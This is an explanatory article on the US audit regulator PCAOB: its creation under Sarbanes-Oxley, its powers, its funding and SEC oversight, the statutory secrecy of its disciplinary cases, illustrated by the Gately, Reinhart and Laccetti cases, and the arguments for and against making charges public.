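# The US audit regulator PCAOB: secret disciplinary cases and political control

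## How the PCAOB is built and who controls it

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created it through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. It is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but it writes the standards that auditors must follow, inspects their work, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, appoints the board's members and must approve its budget and rules.

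### Why auditors have a regulator

The U.S. Code defines an audit as an examination of a company's financial statements by an independent accounting firm to express an opinion on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Auditing and Its Regulators* explains that the SEC requires audited statements when a company registers to sell new securities and every year after that, because investors cannot go through the company's books themselves. Since the duty falls on the company, it hires and pays the auditor. A firm that refuses to approve flattering numbers protects shareholders and future buyers of the stock, but it risks losing the client. By 2002 many firms also sold consulting services to the companies they audited, so losing an audit client could also mean losing consulting fees.

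Before 2002 the accounting profession regulated itself through its own association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how this worked. The AICPA set the auditing standards, and audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls in a peer review programme run by committees of volunteer accountants. From 1977 a five-member Public Oversight Board, drawn from outside the profession, oversaw the reviews. Dues from the audit firms funded the board, and its charter capped its budget at $5.2 million. Nobody in the system could subpoena records or witnesses, and the harshest penalty was in effect loss of membership.

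GAO also reported that the profession's investigators had no legal power to keep what they gathered confidential, which held up their inquiries into alleged audit failures. Confidentiality was therefore raised as a power investigators lacked before the later argument about secrecy.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had let the false accounts through. On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new oversight body. CFO magazine reported that he objected to the existing one, the Public Oversight Board, because the accountants' own association funded it. The board had played no part in the plan, and three days after his announcement its members voted unanimously to shut it down. Its chairman, Bowsher (2002), wrote to Pitt that they "had no other recourse".

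Two plans for a new board then competed. The SEC wanted to create the board through its own rules, and in June it proposed a Public Accountability Board, which its *Commission Formally Proposes Framework of a Public Accountability Board* (2002) presented as private-sector regulation outside the profession's control. The Senate Banking Committee wanted a board established by statute. After ten hearings, it approved its bill by 17 votes to 4, two days before the SEC voted on its own plan. The committee's report on the bill, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), used a witness's phrase, "a bewildering array of monitoring groups", to describe what the new board would replace. Then the WorldCom case broke. After the House and Senate agreed on a common text, the Senate passed it 99 to 0 in July (Ho, 2025, *Can Musk's DOGE Cut Staff at Accounting Firm Oversight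 Board?*), and the president signed the Act on 30 July.

### Four jobs, two of them easy to confuse

Congress gave the PCAOB four main duties. It registers accounting firms, and an unregistered firm may not lawfully prepare an audit report for a listed company or a broker-dealer (section 102 of the Act). It sets standards for auditing, quality control, ethics and independence (section 103), while the Financial Accounting Standards Board sets the accounting rules that companies follow. It inspects registered firms (section 104), and it investigates and disciplines firms and the people who work for them (section 105). Congress added broker-dealer audits to the PCAOB's remit in 2010, after Bernard Madoff's fraud, in which a one-partner accounting firm had vouched for accounts it never examined.

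The board inspects audit firms routinely, whether or not it suspects wrongdoing. Section 104 of the Act requires annual inspections of firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspections at least once every three years of other firms that audit listed companies. Inspectors select particular audits, review the work, and assess the firm's quality controls. The firm may respond to a draft of the report, and the board attaches the response to the final version.

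Part of that report is public. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay out of the public version if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. The board also decided early on to put only the most serious categories of deficiency in the public part, according to a board member's speech, PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*. An inspection ends with the report and a list of things to repair. The details may soon change. In June 2026 the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to revamp the programme, according to Cohn (2026), *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*.

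The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) audit the companies that make up about 80 percent of the value of the listed market, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog.

The SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), the notice that published the board's proposed procedures, describes the steps of a disciplinary proceeding. Staff may first make informal inquiries into a suspected violation. If the board then issues an order of formal investigation, staff can demand documents and testimony from registered firms and their employees. They can only request these from anyone else, including the company whose accounts are in question, unless the SEC issues a subpoena. To bring charges, the board issues an "order instituting proceedings". A hearing officer,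 who cannot be a board member or one of the staff bringing the case, presides over the hearing.

Section 105 of the Act lets the board censure or fine a firm or person, order extra training, suspend or revoke a firm's registration, and suspend or bar an individual. For an ordinary violation, the statutory text caps the fine at $100,000 for a person and $2 million for a firm. The caps rise to $750,000 and $15 million if the conduct was intentional or reckless, or if negligence was repeated. The board must also show one of these kinds of conduct before it can suspend or bar anyone.

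When inspectors find a possible violation, Section 104 directs the board to open an investigation or take disciplinary action "if appropriate". The discretion in that phrase explains most of the difference between inspection findings and sanctions. An inspector may conclude that an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence, and the firm may fix its methods and never face a charge. There can therefore be many bad inspection findings but few sanctions, so neither number should be used as a substitute for the other.

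### A private corporation that companies pay for

Section 101 of the Act makes the PCAOB a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency. Its members and staff are not federal employees, and only an Act of Congress can dissolve it. Early in 2025, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), was pushing mass layoffs across federal agencies, and Ho asked whether it could do the same at the PCAOB. Daniel Goelzer, a founding board member, thought it could not, because the staff are outside the civil service. But Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, pointed out that the same pressure could come through the SEC, which approves the PCAOB's budget. The PCAOB's corporate status does little to protect the board from the SEC's supervision.

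The board has five full-time members. Exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants, and if one of them is the chair, that person must not have practiced for at least five years before appointment. Members may not take money from an accounting firm, except fixed retirement payments. They serve five-year terms, with a limit of two terms.

Congress also staggered the members' terms. Apart from the chair's, the first members' terms ended one per year over the first four years, and anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's term. As a result, three members appointed together in 2026 had terms ending in October of 2026, 2027 and 2029, as listed in JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. If every member served a full term, one seat would normally open each year, and no one group of SEC commissioners could quickly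 choose the whole board.

Most of the PCAOB's money comes from the accounting support fee, a yearly charge on listed companies and broker-dealers. Listed companies split their part of the fee in proportion to their average market value, so a company with 1 percent of the paying companies' combined value pays 1 percent of that part. Broker-dealers pay in proportion to their net capital. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the 2026 fee was $306.0 million, against a budget of $362.1 million.

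Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees, which section 102 of the Act ties to the cost of processing their applications and reports. The profession therefore no longer controls its regulator's funding, as it did with the Public Oversight Board. The PCAOB also does not gain from the fines it imposes, because section 109 sends that money to scholarships for accounting students.

### The SEC's levers

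Before Congress created the PCAOB, the SEC had for decades supervised bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange, which regulate their own members and whose decisions the SEC can review and alter. Congress modeled the SEC's authority over the PCAOB on this arrangement in important respects, according to the Justice Department's Supreme Court brief in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*.

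Under section 101(e), the SEC appoints all five members after consulting the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary, but it does not need their agreement. The vote on the first chair, in 2002, split along party lines. PBS (2002) reported that the commissioners chose William Webster, the Bush administration's candidate, while the two Democrats wanted the pension-fund executive John Biggs, whom they expected to be tougher on the industry. The SEC can now dismiss a member without giving a reason, because the Supreme Court struck down the members' protection against removal in 2010. The printed text of section 107(d)(3) still requires good cause, such as a wilful violation of the law or an unexcused failure to enforce it, as well as notice and a chance for a hearing.

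Under section 109, the SEC must approve both the board's yearly budget and its support fee. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes a statement in which SEC chairman Paul Atkins calls oversight of the board "a crucial check" and likens the fee to a tax on public companies.

Under section 107(b) of the Act, no PCAOB rule or auditing standard takes effect until the SEC approves it, except for the initial standards of 2002–2003. Under section 107, the SEC may also add to the board's existing rules or delete parts of them.

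Under section 107(c), the SEC can review a sanction imposed by the board, either on its own initiative or when the punished firm or person applies. It can cancel, reduce or increase the sanction. Under section 105(e), the review automatically suspends the sanction unless the SEC orders otherwise, and the board may not announce the sanction publicly while the suspension lasts.

Under section 104(h), a firm that disputed a finding in a draft inspection report can ask the SEC to review the final version. A firm can also ask for review when the board decides that the firm has not fixed its quality controls in time. In either case, it has 30 days to ask. Under a rule the SEC published in the Federal Register (2010), the board must withhold the final report during those 30 days unless the firm agrees to earlier publication. If the firm asks for review in time, the disputed passages stay out of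 public view unless the SEC decides otherwise. The SEC wrote at the time that it did not expect firms to appeal routinely just to gain delay. Congress barred the courts from reviewing these SEC decisions.

The SEC also has lesser powers over the board. It can relieve the board of any of its enforcement responsibilities by rule and, after a hearing, censure the board or restrict its activities (section 107(d)). It can assign the board new duties (section 101(c)(5)). Under SEC regulations listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (Regulation P)*, it approves the appointment and removal of the board's hearing officers. The SEC also kept its authority to bring cases against auditors directly.

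The legal scholar Richard Pildes, in *Putting Power Back Into Separation*, argued that the SEC can "direct the Board's every action". He was defending the Act against a constitutional challenge, and his defence was stronger the more complete the SEC's control looked. The Act's text supports his claim on people, money and rules, but is less clear on individual cases. The board must notify the SEC of any investigation that involves a possible breach of the securities laws, and must coordinate with it, but section 105 does not require the SEC's permission to open an investigation or bring a charge. Informal contact probably gives the SEC much of the control over cases that the text does not. Ho writes that the SEC's accounting staff work with the board all year so that its major decisions do not come as a surprise.

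### The two disputes

Most arguments about the PCAOB concern two features of this design, the first of which is secrecy. Disciplinary hearings are closed unless the board finds good cause to open them and the parties consent, so investors may keep relying on an auditor without knowing that the board has charged it. The board's leaders and the audit firms have long disagreed about whether investors should be told before the case is over.

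The second is political control, or how far elected officials and the commissioners they appoint should be able to decide who sits on the board, what it spends and how hard it presses the firms. In August 2026 the board published inspection reports that showed striking improvement at the Big Four. The post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog asked whether the firms had really improved or a deregulatory SEC had pushed the board to go easier on them. Much of the evidence that would answer this question is in files that the Act keeps confidential.

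## How a disciplinary case stays secret until it is final

A contested PCAOB case goes from the enforcement staff to a hearing officer, then to the board and, if the accused auditor appeals again, to the SEC. Investors normally learn of it only at the end. Section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps almost every stage secret through separate provisions for the investigation file, the hearing and the announcement of a sanction.

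### From inquiry to charge

Many cases begin with inspections. In Bloomberg Law's *An Introduction to the PCAOB Enforcement Program* (2013), members of the board's enforcement staff wrote that they also act on news reports, company filings, tips from the public and referrals from other regulators. They drop many matters after an informal inquiry. When they ask the board for an order of formal investigation, they tell it which audits concern them and which standards the auditors may have broken.

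Under Section 105(b)(5)(A), everything that the board and its staff prepare or receive in connection with an inspection or investigation is confidential, as are their deliberations. The material is also privileged, so a shareholder who sues over false accounts cannot obtain it through the courts. A journalist cannot get it from a federal agency through a freedom-of-information request either. The protection lasts until someone presents the material in a public proceeding or the board releases it under the Act's disciplinary procedures.

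Some officials may see the file earlier. The board can share anything with the SEC. It can also share material with the Attorney General, other federal financial regulators, state licensing authorities, and state attorneys general conducting a criminal investigation, but only if it decides sharing is necessary to protect investors or serve the purposes of the Act. All of them must keep it confidential. The board's rulebook, PCAOB's *Section 5. Investigations and Adjudications*, adds foreign audit regulators and the self-regulatory bodies that supervise broker-dealers. The list does not include investors or the audit committees through which companies choose their auditors.

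Rule 5108 makes the records confidential "in the hands of the Board", so it restrains the board and its staff. It does not bar the firm under investigation from disclosing the investigation, but the firm has no obvious reason to do so. Even the company whose accounts are at issue may not know that the board is investigating its auditor, according to Mondaq's *An Assessment Of The PCAOB’s Enforcement Program To Date Under Sarbanes-Oxley* (2012).

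Before the staff recommend charges, they typically send the auditor a charging letter that sets out the facts and the alleged violations. Rule 5109(d) leaves this notice to the staff's discretion but entitles the auditor to submit a written statement of position, which the staff must forward to the board if they recommend charges. The auditor can support the statement with expert reports. The board therefore hears both sides before it votes, and nobody outside the case knows that a vote is coming.

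If the board votes to charge, its secretary notifies the accused under Rule 5201. Section 105 of the Act requires the board to bring specific charges and tell the accused what they are, but does not provide for telling the public. Claudius Modesti, then the board's enforcement director, understood the Act to require confidentiality from the charge onward. Modesti (2010) told New York accountants in *The Need for Transparency in PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings* that this made the PCAOB "virtually unique among similar regulators".

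At this point the auditor can settle or contest the case. An auditor who settles agrees to an order and a sanction, so there is normally no appeal to wait for and the board publishes the order. Contested cases stay secret for much longer.

### The closed hearing

In a contested case, the secretary assigns the hearing officer, a lawyer who works for the PCAOB. The PCAOB's guide for respondents (the accused firms and individuals) compares the hearing to a trial. The respondent usually has 20 days to answer the charges. Both sides then call and cross-examine witnesses, and the staff must prove that a violation more likely than not occurred. The hearing officer writes an initial decision, which the board expects within 60 days of the last briefs, and the secretary sends it to the parties.

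Section 105(c)(2) of the Act closes hearings unless the board finds good cause and the parties consent, and Rule 5203 repeats this. A respondent could therefore refuse a public hearing even if the board concluded that investors urgently needed to know about the case. Since the Act requires the consent of "the parties", one partner could presumably keep a hearing closed even if the firm and the other accused partners wanted it open. A respondent who wants a public hearing also needs the board to agree that there is good cause.

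Few respondents are likely to want an open hearing, because it would reveal the allegations to clients the auditor was still trying to keep. If the hearing is closed, the auditor can continue signing audit reports and taking on new clients who don't know about the charges. An auditor who expects to win might like public vindication, but a private win also leaves their reputation unharmed, because the public never learned of the charges. If the auditor loses, the conduct may be several years old by the time it becomes public, and Modesti complained that firms could then dismiss it as "old news".

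In October 2010 the board's acting chairman, Daniel Goelzer, told its advisory group that the board had never litigated a case in public. He said this was because there was no incentive to consent to public proceedings (PCAOB 2010). In 2013 the board's staff wrote in Bloomberg Law that they were litigating against 19 respondents, whom the law prevented them from naming.

Either side can ask the board to review the hearing officer's initial decision, usually within 30 days, and the board can also review it on its own initiative. The enforcement staff who brought the case may not advise the board on the outcome. If nobody seeks review, the secretary issues a notice of finality and the initial decision becomes the board's decision.

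### How the stay delays both sanction and news

Even a final decision by the board is not yet public. Under section 105(e), an appeal to the SEC automatically suspends the sanction. To get this suspension, known as a stay, the auditor does not have to show that the appeal has merit or that the sanction would do irreparable harm. The SEC can end the stay at any time without a hearing, and the Act requires it to set up a faster procedure for deciding, in suitable cases, how long a stay should last. Until the SEC acts, an auditor whom the board has expelled may keep auditing listed companies.

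The public learns of a sanction late because section 105(d)(1)(C) tells the board to report it "once any stay on the imposition of such sanction has been lifted". The board therefore withholds its opinions until the SEC lifts the stay or the opportunity for review has passed, according to PCAOB's *Enforcement Actions*, the web page where the board posts its orders.

The same subsection requires the board to report sanctions to the SEC and to the state or foreign authorities that license the auditor, but this requirement does not mention the stay. Read literally, the Act lets a state licensing board learn of an expulsion while the auditor's clients and their shareholders remain unaware.

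A court can suspend a penalty during an appeal without hiding the judgment, and Congress could have written section 105 to work the same way. There is a fair argument for not ruining an accountant's practice before the appeal is over, but the section also keeps the case secret when an auditor appeals in order to keep working.

### Gately & Associates

The first contested case to reach the SEC concerned Gately & Associates, a Florida accounting firm whose owner and only employee was James Gately. The facts come from the SEC's *Opinion of the Commission* (2010), which ended his appeal.

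PCAOB inspectors began trying to arrange an inspection in early 2007. Gately was undergoing medical treatment near Miami, his files were in storage in Orlando, and he later reported a stolen computer and a fire. The inspectors moved the date several times, offered to do the work remotely and finally set a deadline of 28 December. He missed it and had produced none of the records. He had told them more than once that he might give up the firm's registration, but did not. Between August 2007 and February 2008 he issued 14 audit reports for listed companies, including the two whose audits the inspectors had chosen to examine.

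The board charged Gately and the firm in April 2008 with failing to cooperate. He did not dispute that he had missed the deadlines, so the hearing officer decided the case from written submissions, revoked the firm's registration and barred him permanently. The board upheld this decision on 4 June 2009. Gately applied to the SEC on 26 June, which triggered the stay, and the SEC upheld the sanctions on 5 August 2010.

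By Modesti's count, the firm issued 29 audit reports in the more than two years between the charge and the public disclosure of the case, on top of the 14 from the period of the failed inspection. Until then, clients and shareholders did not know that the board had charged the auditor or that it had decided in June 2009 to expel him.

Gately issued those 29 reports over two periods of about fourteen months each. Until the board's decision in June 2009, he had every right to keep auditing, and publishing the charge would only have warned his clients. After the decision, only the stay on his sanction let him continue. Modesti's figure isn't broken down by period, so it doesn't show whether the secrecy or the suspended sanction exposed investors to more risk. It also doesn't show that any of the 29 audits was bad. The SEC said of the earlier 14 audits that nobody could tell whether Gately had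 done them properly, because he had handed over none of the records. Goelzer, who used the case to argue for a change in the law, conceded that the information "may or may not have made a difference" to clients and investors.

Modesti and Goelzer both date the disclosure to the SEC's decision in August 2010, but the date is less clear than that. The SEC's *Order Denying Request for Non-Public Hearing* (2009), dated 23 October, rejected Gately's request for a private review because SEC proceedings are public by default. SEC staff had kept the papers confidential while the SEC considered the request, and the order gave Gately ten days to ask the SEC to protect particular information. The appeal was therefore formally public more than nine months before the decision. Yet J. Robert Brown, a later member of the board, wrote in a note on the PCAOB's website that confidentiality usually lasts until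 the SEC issues its decision. Someone who knew where to look could probably have found the case at the SEC earlier, but the board could not announce it, and few investors search SEC dockets for an auditor they have no reason to suspect.

Even the SEC's decision did not clearly put the sanctions into effect, and the board had to ask whether the stay was still running. The SEC answered on 22 October with its *Order Terminating Stay* (2010), eleven weeks after it agreed that Gately should not audit listed companies.

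### Cases that end without a sanction

Section 105(d) requires a public report only when the board imposes a sanction. If the staff close an investigation, or the hearing officer or the board finds no violation, the file stays confidential. According to Mondaq's article, which is written from the defence perspective, the public is unlikely ever to learn of such cases.

Secrecy is uncontroversial for investigations that lead to no charge. Modesti thought the names of people the staff had investigated without charging should stay private. But the rule also hides cases that the staff bring and lose, so outsiders cannot work out how often the board's charges fail.

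When an auditor loses before the board but wins later, the case is public. Cynthia Reinhart, a partner at KPMG, led the audit of Thornburg Mortgage, a lender that collapsed in the financial crisis. A letter from her lawyers, Hogan Lovells (2018), cites fourteen days of testimony that she gave to the board's investigators between January 2009 and January 2010. The board's file number, given in *Opening Brief of Cynthia C. Reinhart* (Reinhart, 2017), dates from 2012. The board sanctioned her, she appealed, and in April 2018 the SEC had still not ruled. It eventually cancelled the sanctions, as Compliance Week reported. Had the hearing officer or the board cleared her, the case would probably have remained unknown. Her case, which depended on difficult accounting judgments, also ran far longer than Gately's, in which there was little to argue about.

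Mark Laccetti, a partner at Ernst & Young, won later still. The board suspended him for two years and fined him $85,000. He appealed in March 2015, and the SEC upheld the sanction in its *Opinion of the Commission*. The docket, the SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-16430*, lists a separate order ending the stay after that opinion, as in Gately's case. In March 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the case because the board had refused to let an accounting expert help Laccetti's lawyer during the investigators' interview. The SEC then vacated the sanction, but it had already published its finding against him. Secrecy is supposed to prevent this kind of harm, but under section 105 it ends with the SEC's review, so it does not protect against errors that only a court corrects.

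### The SEC gave up private cases in the 1980s

The SEC can bring a case against the same auditor for the same conduct, and it publishes the charges when it begins the proceeding. The hearing is open to the public, as is any oral argument before the commissioners, so the public can also see when the SEC's staff fail to prove their case.

Under an older rule, known as Rule 2(e), the SEC presumed that disciplinary proceedings against accountants and lawyers should be private. According to Modesti, respondents had the same reasons to delay that he saw at the PCAOB, and cases against the major accounting firms often took many years. The SEC reversed the presumption in the late 1980s. In a July 1988 notice, quoted in its order in the Gately appeal, it reasoned in part that public scrutiny protects the accused by guarding against "the abuse of power by governmental entities".

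In 2002 Congress gave the PCAOB a stricter version of a secrecy policy that the SEC had dropped about fourteen years earlier. The SEC did so by amending its own rule, but the PCAOB cannot do the same because its secrecy is required by statute. In 2010 the PCAOB asked Congress to make its proceedings public, and the bills that followed are part of a longer debate over whether investors should learn of charges before they are proved.

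Under current law, what investors learn depends partly on whether the PCAOB or the SEC takes the case. The two often divide the work. According to Mondaq, the PCAOB sometimes pursues the auditor while the SEC investigates the company, and at other times the SEC takes over everything and asks the PCAOB's staff to stand down. An auditor's clients may therefore hear of a charge immediately or years later for reasons unrelated to its seriousness.

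### What the published order contains

When a sanction becomes public, section 105(d)(2) requires the board to give the auditor's name, the sanction and the basis for it. The board must also have written a statement under section 105(c)(3) that identifies what the auditor did, which provisions this violated and why the sanction is justified. The Act does not say whether the board must name the company whose audit was at issue. The enforcement staff have a policy on what to recommend in settled cases, which make up most of the published orders, and they narrowed that policy in July 2026.

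Under the earlier policy, which the PCAOB (2022) issued in April 2022, the staff generally recommended naming the client if the case involved a deficient audit or a breach of the rules on auditor independence. The new statement from the PCAOB (2026), dated 10 July, drops independence cases from the list. In cases about deficient audits, the staff will now generally recommend naming the client only if one of these conditions holds:

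- the company has already publicly disclosed or admitted relevant concerns about its accounts or financial controls;
- another regulator has taken, or plans to take, public action against the company, its directors or its officers over the same core facts;
- a public proceeding has found that the company, or one of its directors or officers, engaged in relevant misconduct.

The staff can consider other circumstances, and the board can reject their recommendation. But the conditions mostly describe companies whose troubles are already public or soon will be. The new policy generally does not cover companies that have disclosed nothing, even though their shareholders would learn the most from the name.

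The board's first orders under the policy, dated 21 and 23 July, did not identify the clients, whereas two orders from January had done so, according to the *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update* (2026) by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends accounting firms. The board had used similar criteria before. *Auditing Watchdog Hides Information from Investors*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports Brown's count that 16 of the 20 settled orders in the first eight months of 2019 did not name the client. The staff had only recently announced the criteria when Brown gave that figure, so some of the omissions probably had other causes.

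The argument for leaving out a company's name is that the case is against its auditor. The board has no authority over the company, which may have had no chance to respond. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB staff narrows circumstances for naming issuers in settled enforcement orders*, reports that some experts think naming a company in an order against its auditor can wrongly suggest that the company's own accounts are false. A PCAOB spokesperson told Ho that the change puts the focus on the auditor and makes the board's practice consistent with that of other regulators.

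Three weeks later the staff changed their position on denials. PCAOB settlements have long let auditors accept an order "without admitting or denying" the findings, and the staff routinely required them to promise not to deny the findings publicly afterwards. In a statement of 31 July, the PCAOB (2026) announced that its staff would no longer routinely ask for this promise or seek to enforce promises already made. The board may still demand an admission in a particular case, although the staff do not usually recommend it.

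The staff were following the SEC, which had repealed its own ban on denials earlier in the year. Mondaq's *The SEC Finally Admits It* quotes Commissioner Hester Peirce, who had long wanted the repeal, as saying that settlements "shrouded in forced silence" did not serve the markets. A regulator's power to stop people from disputing what it says about them is hard to defend. But Richard Chambers, a former head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, warned in *PCAOB enforcement staff drops routine no-deny requirement in settlements, citing SEC alignment* (Ho, 2026) that a firm could pay a large penalty and then dispute the findings behind it, leaving investors confused about what had happened. He advised audit committees to ask such a firm what it disputes and why it settled.

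They would have little information besides the firm's answer. A settled case has no public hearing, and section 105(b)(5) keeps the working papers and testimony confidential even after the order is published, except for what the board includes in it. If the order also omits the client's name, a reader cannot compare the findings with the company's published accounts.

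## Arguments for and against making charges public

On 5 August 2010, the day the SEC rejected Gately's appeal, the PCAOB's acting chairman, Daniel Goelzer, told the board's staff to prepare a request to Congress. He wanted disciplinary hearings to be public unless there was a good reason to close a particular one. The PCAOB (2010) announced that three other board members supported him.

Later that month he wrote to the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee to propose an amendment (Hamilton, 2010, *PCAOB Asks Congress to Make Disciplinary Proceedings Public*). A case would become public once the board voted to charge someone, though the board could still close a proceeding to the public where appropriate. Inspections would stay as confidential as before. Congress has not passed any version of the amendment, and the accounting profession has consistently opposed it.

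### What the reformers wanted to open

Arguments about the PCAOB's secrecy often run together three things that the Act protects for different reasons.

| What is secret | Main reason for secrecy | Under the 2010 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of an investigation | Some investigations end without a charge | Stays secret |
| Inspection and investigation files | Firms speak more freely if outsiders cannot use what they say | Stay secret, except for evidence used at a public hearing |
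| Charges and hearings | An unproven charge can ruin an auditor's reputation | Become public |

The proposal Goelzer described in PCAOB's *Legislative Proposal on Public Enforcement Proceedings* would also have kept private the stage at which an auditor answers the charges that the staff intend to recommend. The misunderstanding still persisted at a House hearing in September 2016, where Representatives Scott Garrett and Brad Sherman asked the board's chair, James Doty, whether he wanted to announce investigations. Doty replied that he was seeking "only the ability to publicize the facts" once the board files charges, according to *Garrett joins Grassley and Reed in sponsoring PCAOB Enforcement Transparency Act*, an article by the Maryland accountants' association (MACPA).

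### The case for publicity

Modesti made the fullest case for making charges public in a speech in September 2010, and later supporters have mostly repeated his five arguments. His first was that publicity helps the people who rely on audits. An audit committee that hears of a serious charge can question its auditor or hire another one, and investors can decide how far to trust the accounts. Gately's clients and their shareholders could do neither. The accounting professor Joseph Carcello, whose chair was partly named after Ernst & Young, thought it even worse that a charged auditor can keep signing audit reports however serious the charge (*Statement of Joseph V. Carcello*, 2012). Publicity would not itself stop this, but clients could decide whether to accept it.

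Secrecy also benefits auditors who litigate, whether or not they expect to win. William Ryan, the board's deputy enforcement director, gave the example of Kabani & Company, an accounting firm that the board sanctioned in 2015. He said the firm "wanted to continue in business while keeping the alleged misconduct quiet" (quoted in Ho 2022, *Enforcement Staff Supports Legislation to Make PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Public*). A federal appeals court later saw signs of an attempted cover-up, including backdated sign-offs and altered metadata. Ryan was probably right that Kabani had a weak case, but secrecy cannot be the only reason it fought, because it went to the appeals court after the SEC had ruled against it and the charges were no longer secret.

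Litigation takes up staff time that could go to other investigations. Modesti said his staff had spent over 17,000 hours litigating three cases involving partners at major international firms, not counting the earlier investigations, and two of the cases were still going on. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about eight and a half years of one person's work. But Modesti did not estimate how much of this time was due to secrecy, and a partner facing a suspension might well contest a public charge too.

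Modesti also argued that outsiders cannot judge the board's enforcement programme if they don't know whom it has charged or how often it loses. Hamilton (2011) reports Senator Jack Reed's complaint that the secrecy shields cases from Congress as well as the public. Ryan said his own staff should be "held to account" when they bring a case and lose. This argument holds even if the accused auditors are innocent, because publicity would also expose any bad cases the board brought. Even a critic of the PCAOB therefore has some reason to want open hearings.

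Finally, Modesti thought that secrecy weakens deterrence, because other auditors may not learn for years what conduct led the board to act. NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, reported in 2017 that Reed had said open proceedings can also deter misconduct by making auditors think they are more likely to get caught. Deterrence is probably the weakest of the five arguments. Most published orders are settlements, which do not wait for an appeal, so the profession already learns about most violations fairly quickly. Auditors would learn from a contested charge what the board thinks the rules require, but the hearing officer might disagree.

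Supporters often add that the SEC publishes its charges when it brings the same kind of case. Board member Steven Harris said in a statement on the PCAOB's website that the board should also follow the practice of other agencies, such as the Labor Department and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Carcello found the comparison with the SEC the most compelling argument, because the SEC closely supervises the PCAOB.

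### The case for secrecy

The accountants' association, the AICPA, has led the opposition to public charges. In *Written Testimony of Barry C. Melancon, CPA* (2012), its president argued that auditors depend on their reputation and that publishing an unproven charge "may end an individual auditor's career or audit firm's existence". An audit opinion is useful to a company only if outsiders trust the firm that signed it. A company that keeps a charged auditor may have to defend that choice to its shareholders and lenders, so it has a reason to switch auditors even if it thinks the charge is wrong.

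Arthur Andersen is the best-known example. After the Justice Department indicted the firm in March 2002, many clients left before any verdict. Little of the firm remained when the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. But an indictment is much more serious than a PCAOB charge, and the Enron scandal had already damaged Andersen's reputation.

In a 2004 letter to the SEC, *PCAOB Proposed Rules on Investigations and Adjudications*, Deloitte warned that merely starting a disciplinary proceeding could make it "practically impossible" for some firms to continue. It wanted firms to have a guaranteed right to advance warning of charges, which the board's rules leave to the staff's discretion. It also objected that firms could not ask the board to review the staff's demands for documents, and that the rules set no minimum time for answering them. Deloitte was not arguing about publicity,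 since the Act already closed the hearings.

These complaints support Melancon's second argument, which is about due process. The PCAOB is a private corporation, so it does not have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. In Melancon's view, Congress kept the proceedings confidential partly because the accused lack the act's protections. The SEC, which must follow the act, reviews the board's sanctions, but public charges would damage an auditor's reputation long before that review.

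Carcello answered that the board charges an auditor only after a long investigation with documents and sworn testimony, and only if its members vote to do so. Two of the five members were then accountants and two were lawyers who had spent much of their careers representing companies and auditors, so he thought the accused faced "a jury of their peers". But a jury does not bring the charge, and it hears evidence from both sides before it decides. The board decides whether to bring a charge based on written submissions, and may later hear the appeal in the same case. Its vote shows that the charge is serious but does not establish that it is true. If charges had been public, Cynthia Reinhart, the KPMG partner whose sanctions the SEC eventually cancelled, might have stood publicly accused for more than five years.

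Melancon also considered the reform unnecessary, because the PCAOB can refer a case to the SEC when the public needs to know. This is hard to reconcile with his first argument, that unproven charges are so destructive that they must stay secret, since the same charges would become public if the SEC brought them. Referral also requires the SEC to take on the case, so the PCAOB cannot warn investors by itself.

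### Candour and the files

Another argument for confidentiality is that firms may tell the regulator more if their answers stay private. *The Sarbanes Oxley Privilege For Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Materials* (2015), an article by the lawyer Morris in the online edition of the Harvard Business Law Review, starts from the failure of the profession's earlier self-regulation. The old Public Oversight Board blamed its ineffectiveness partly on its inability to keep its files from people suing audit firms. The SEC warned in 2002 that firms might be "less forthcoming" with a new regulator if their answers could be used in private lawsuits.

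Morris explains that the privilege lets a firm concede a mistake and repair it, because the Act keeps the firm's exchanges with inspectors out of court. When inspectors criticise an audit, the firm often agrees to do a missing check or change its methods. Without the privilege, a shareholder could use that agreement in a lawsuit as evidence that the original audit was inadequate, so a firm worried about this would do better to dispute every criticism. The PCAOB reported in the years up to 2009 that firms routinely agreed to do additional audit work and change their quality controls. That fits Morris's account, although nobody can compare it with how the same firms would have behaved without the privilege.

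Deloitte said Congress gave the board wide access to firms' information in exchange for keeping it confidential. It pointed out that many state laws protect accountants' working papers, but that the board does not accept this as a reason for firms to withhold them.

Most of this supports protecting files but gives little reason to keep charges secret. By the time the board brings a charge, it already has the firm's documents and testimony, and the charge can describe what an auditor did without releasing any of them.

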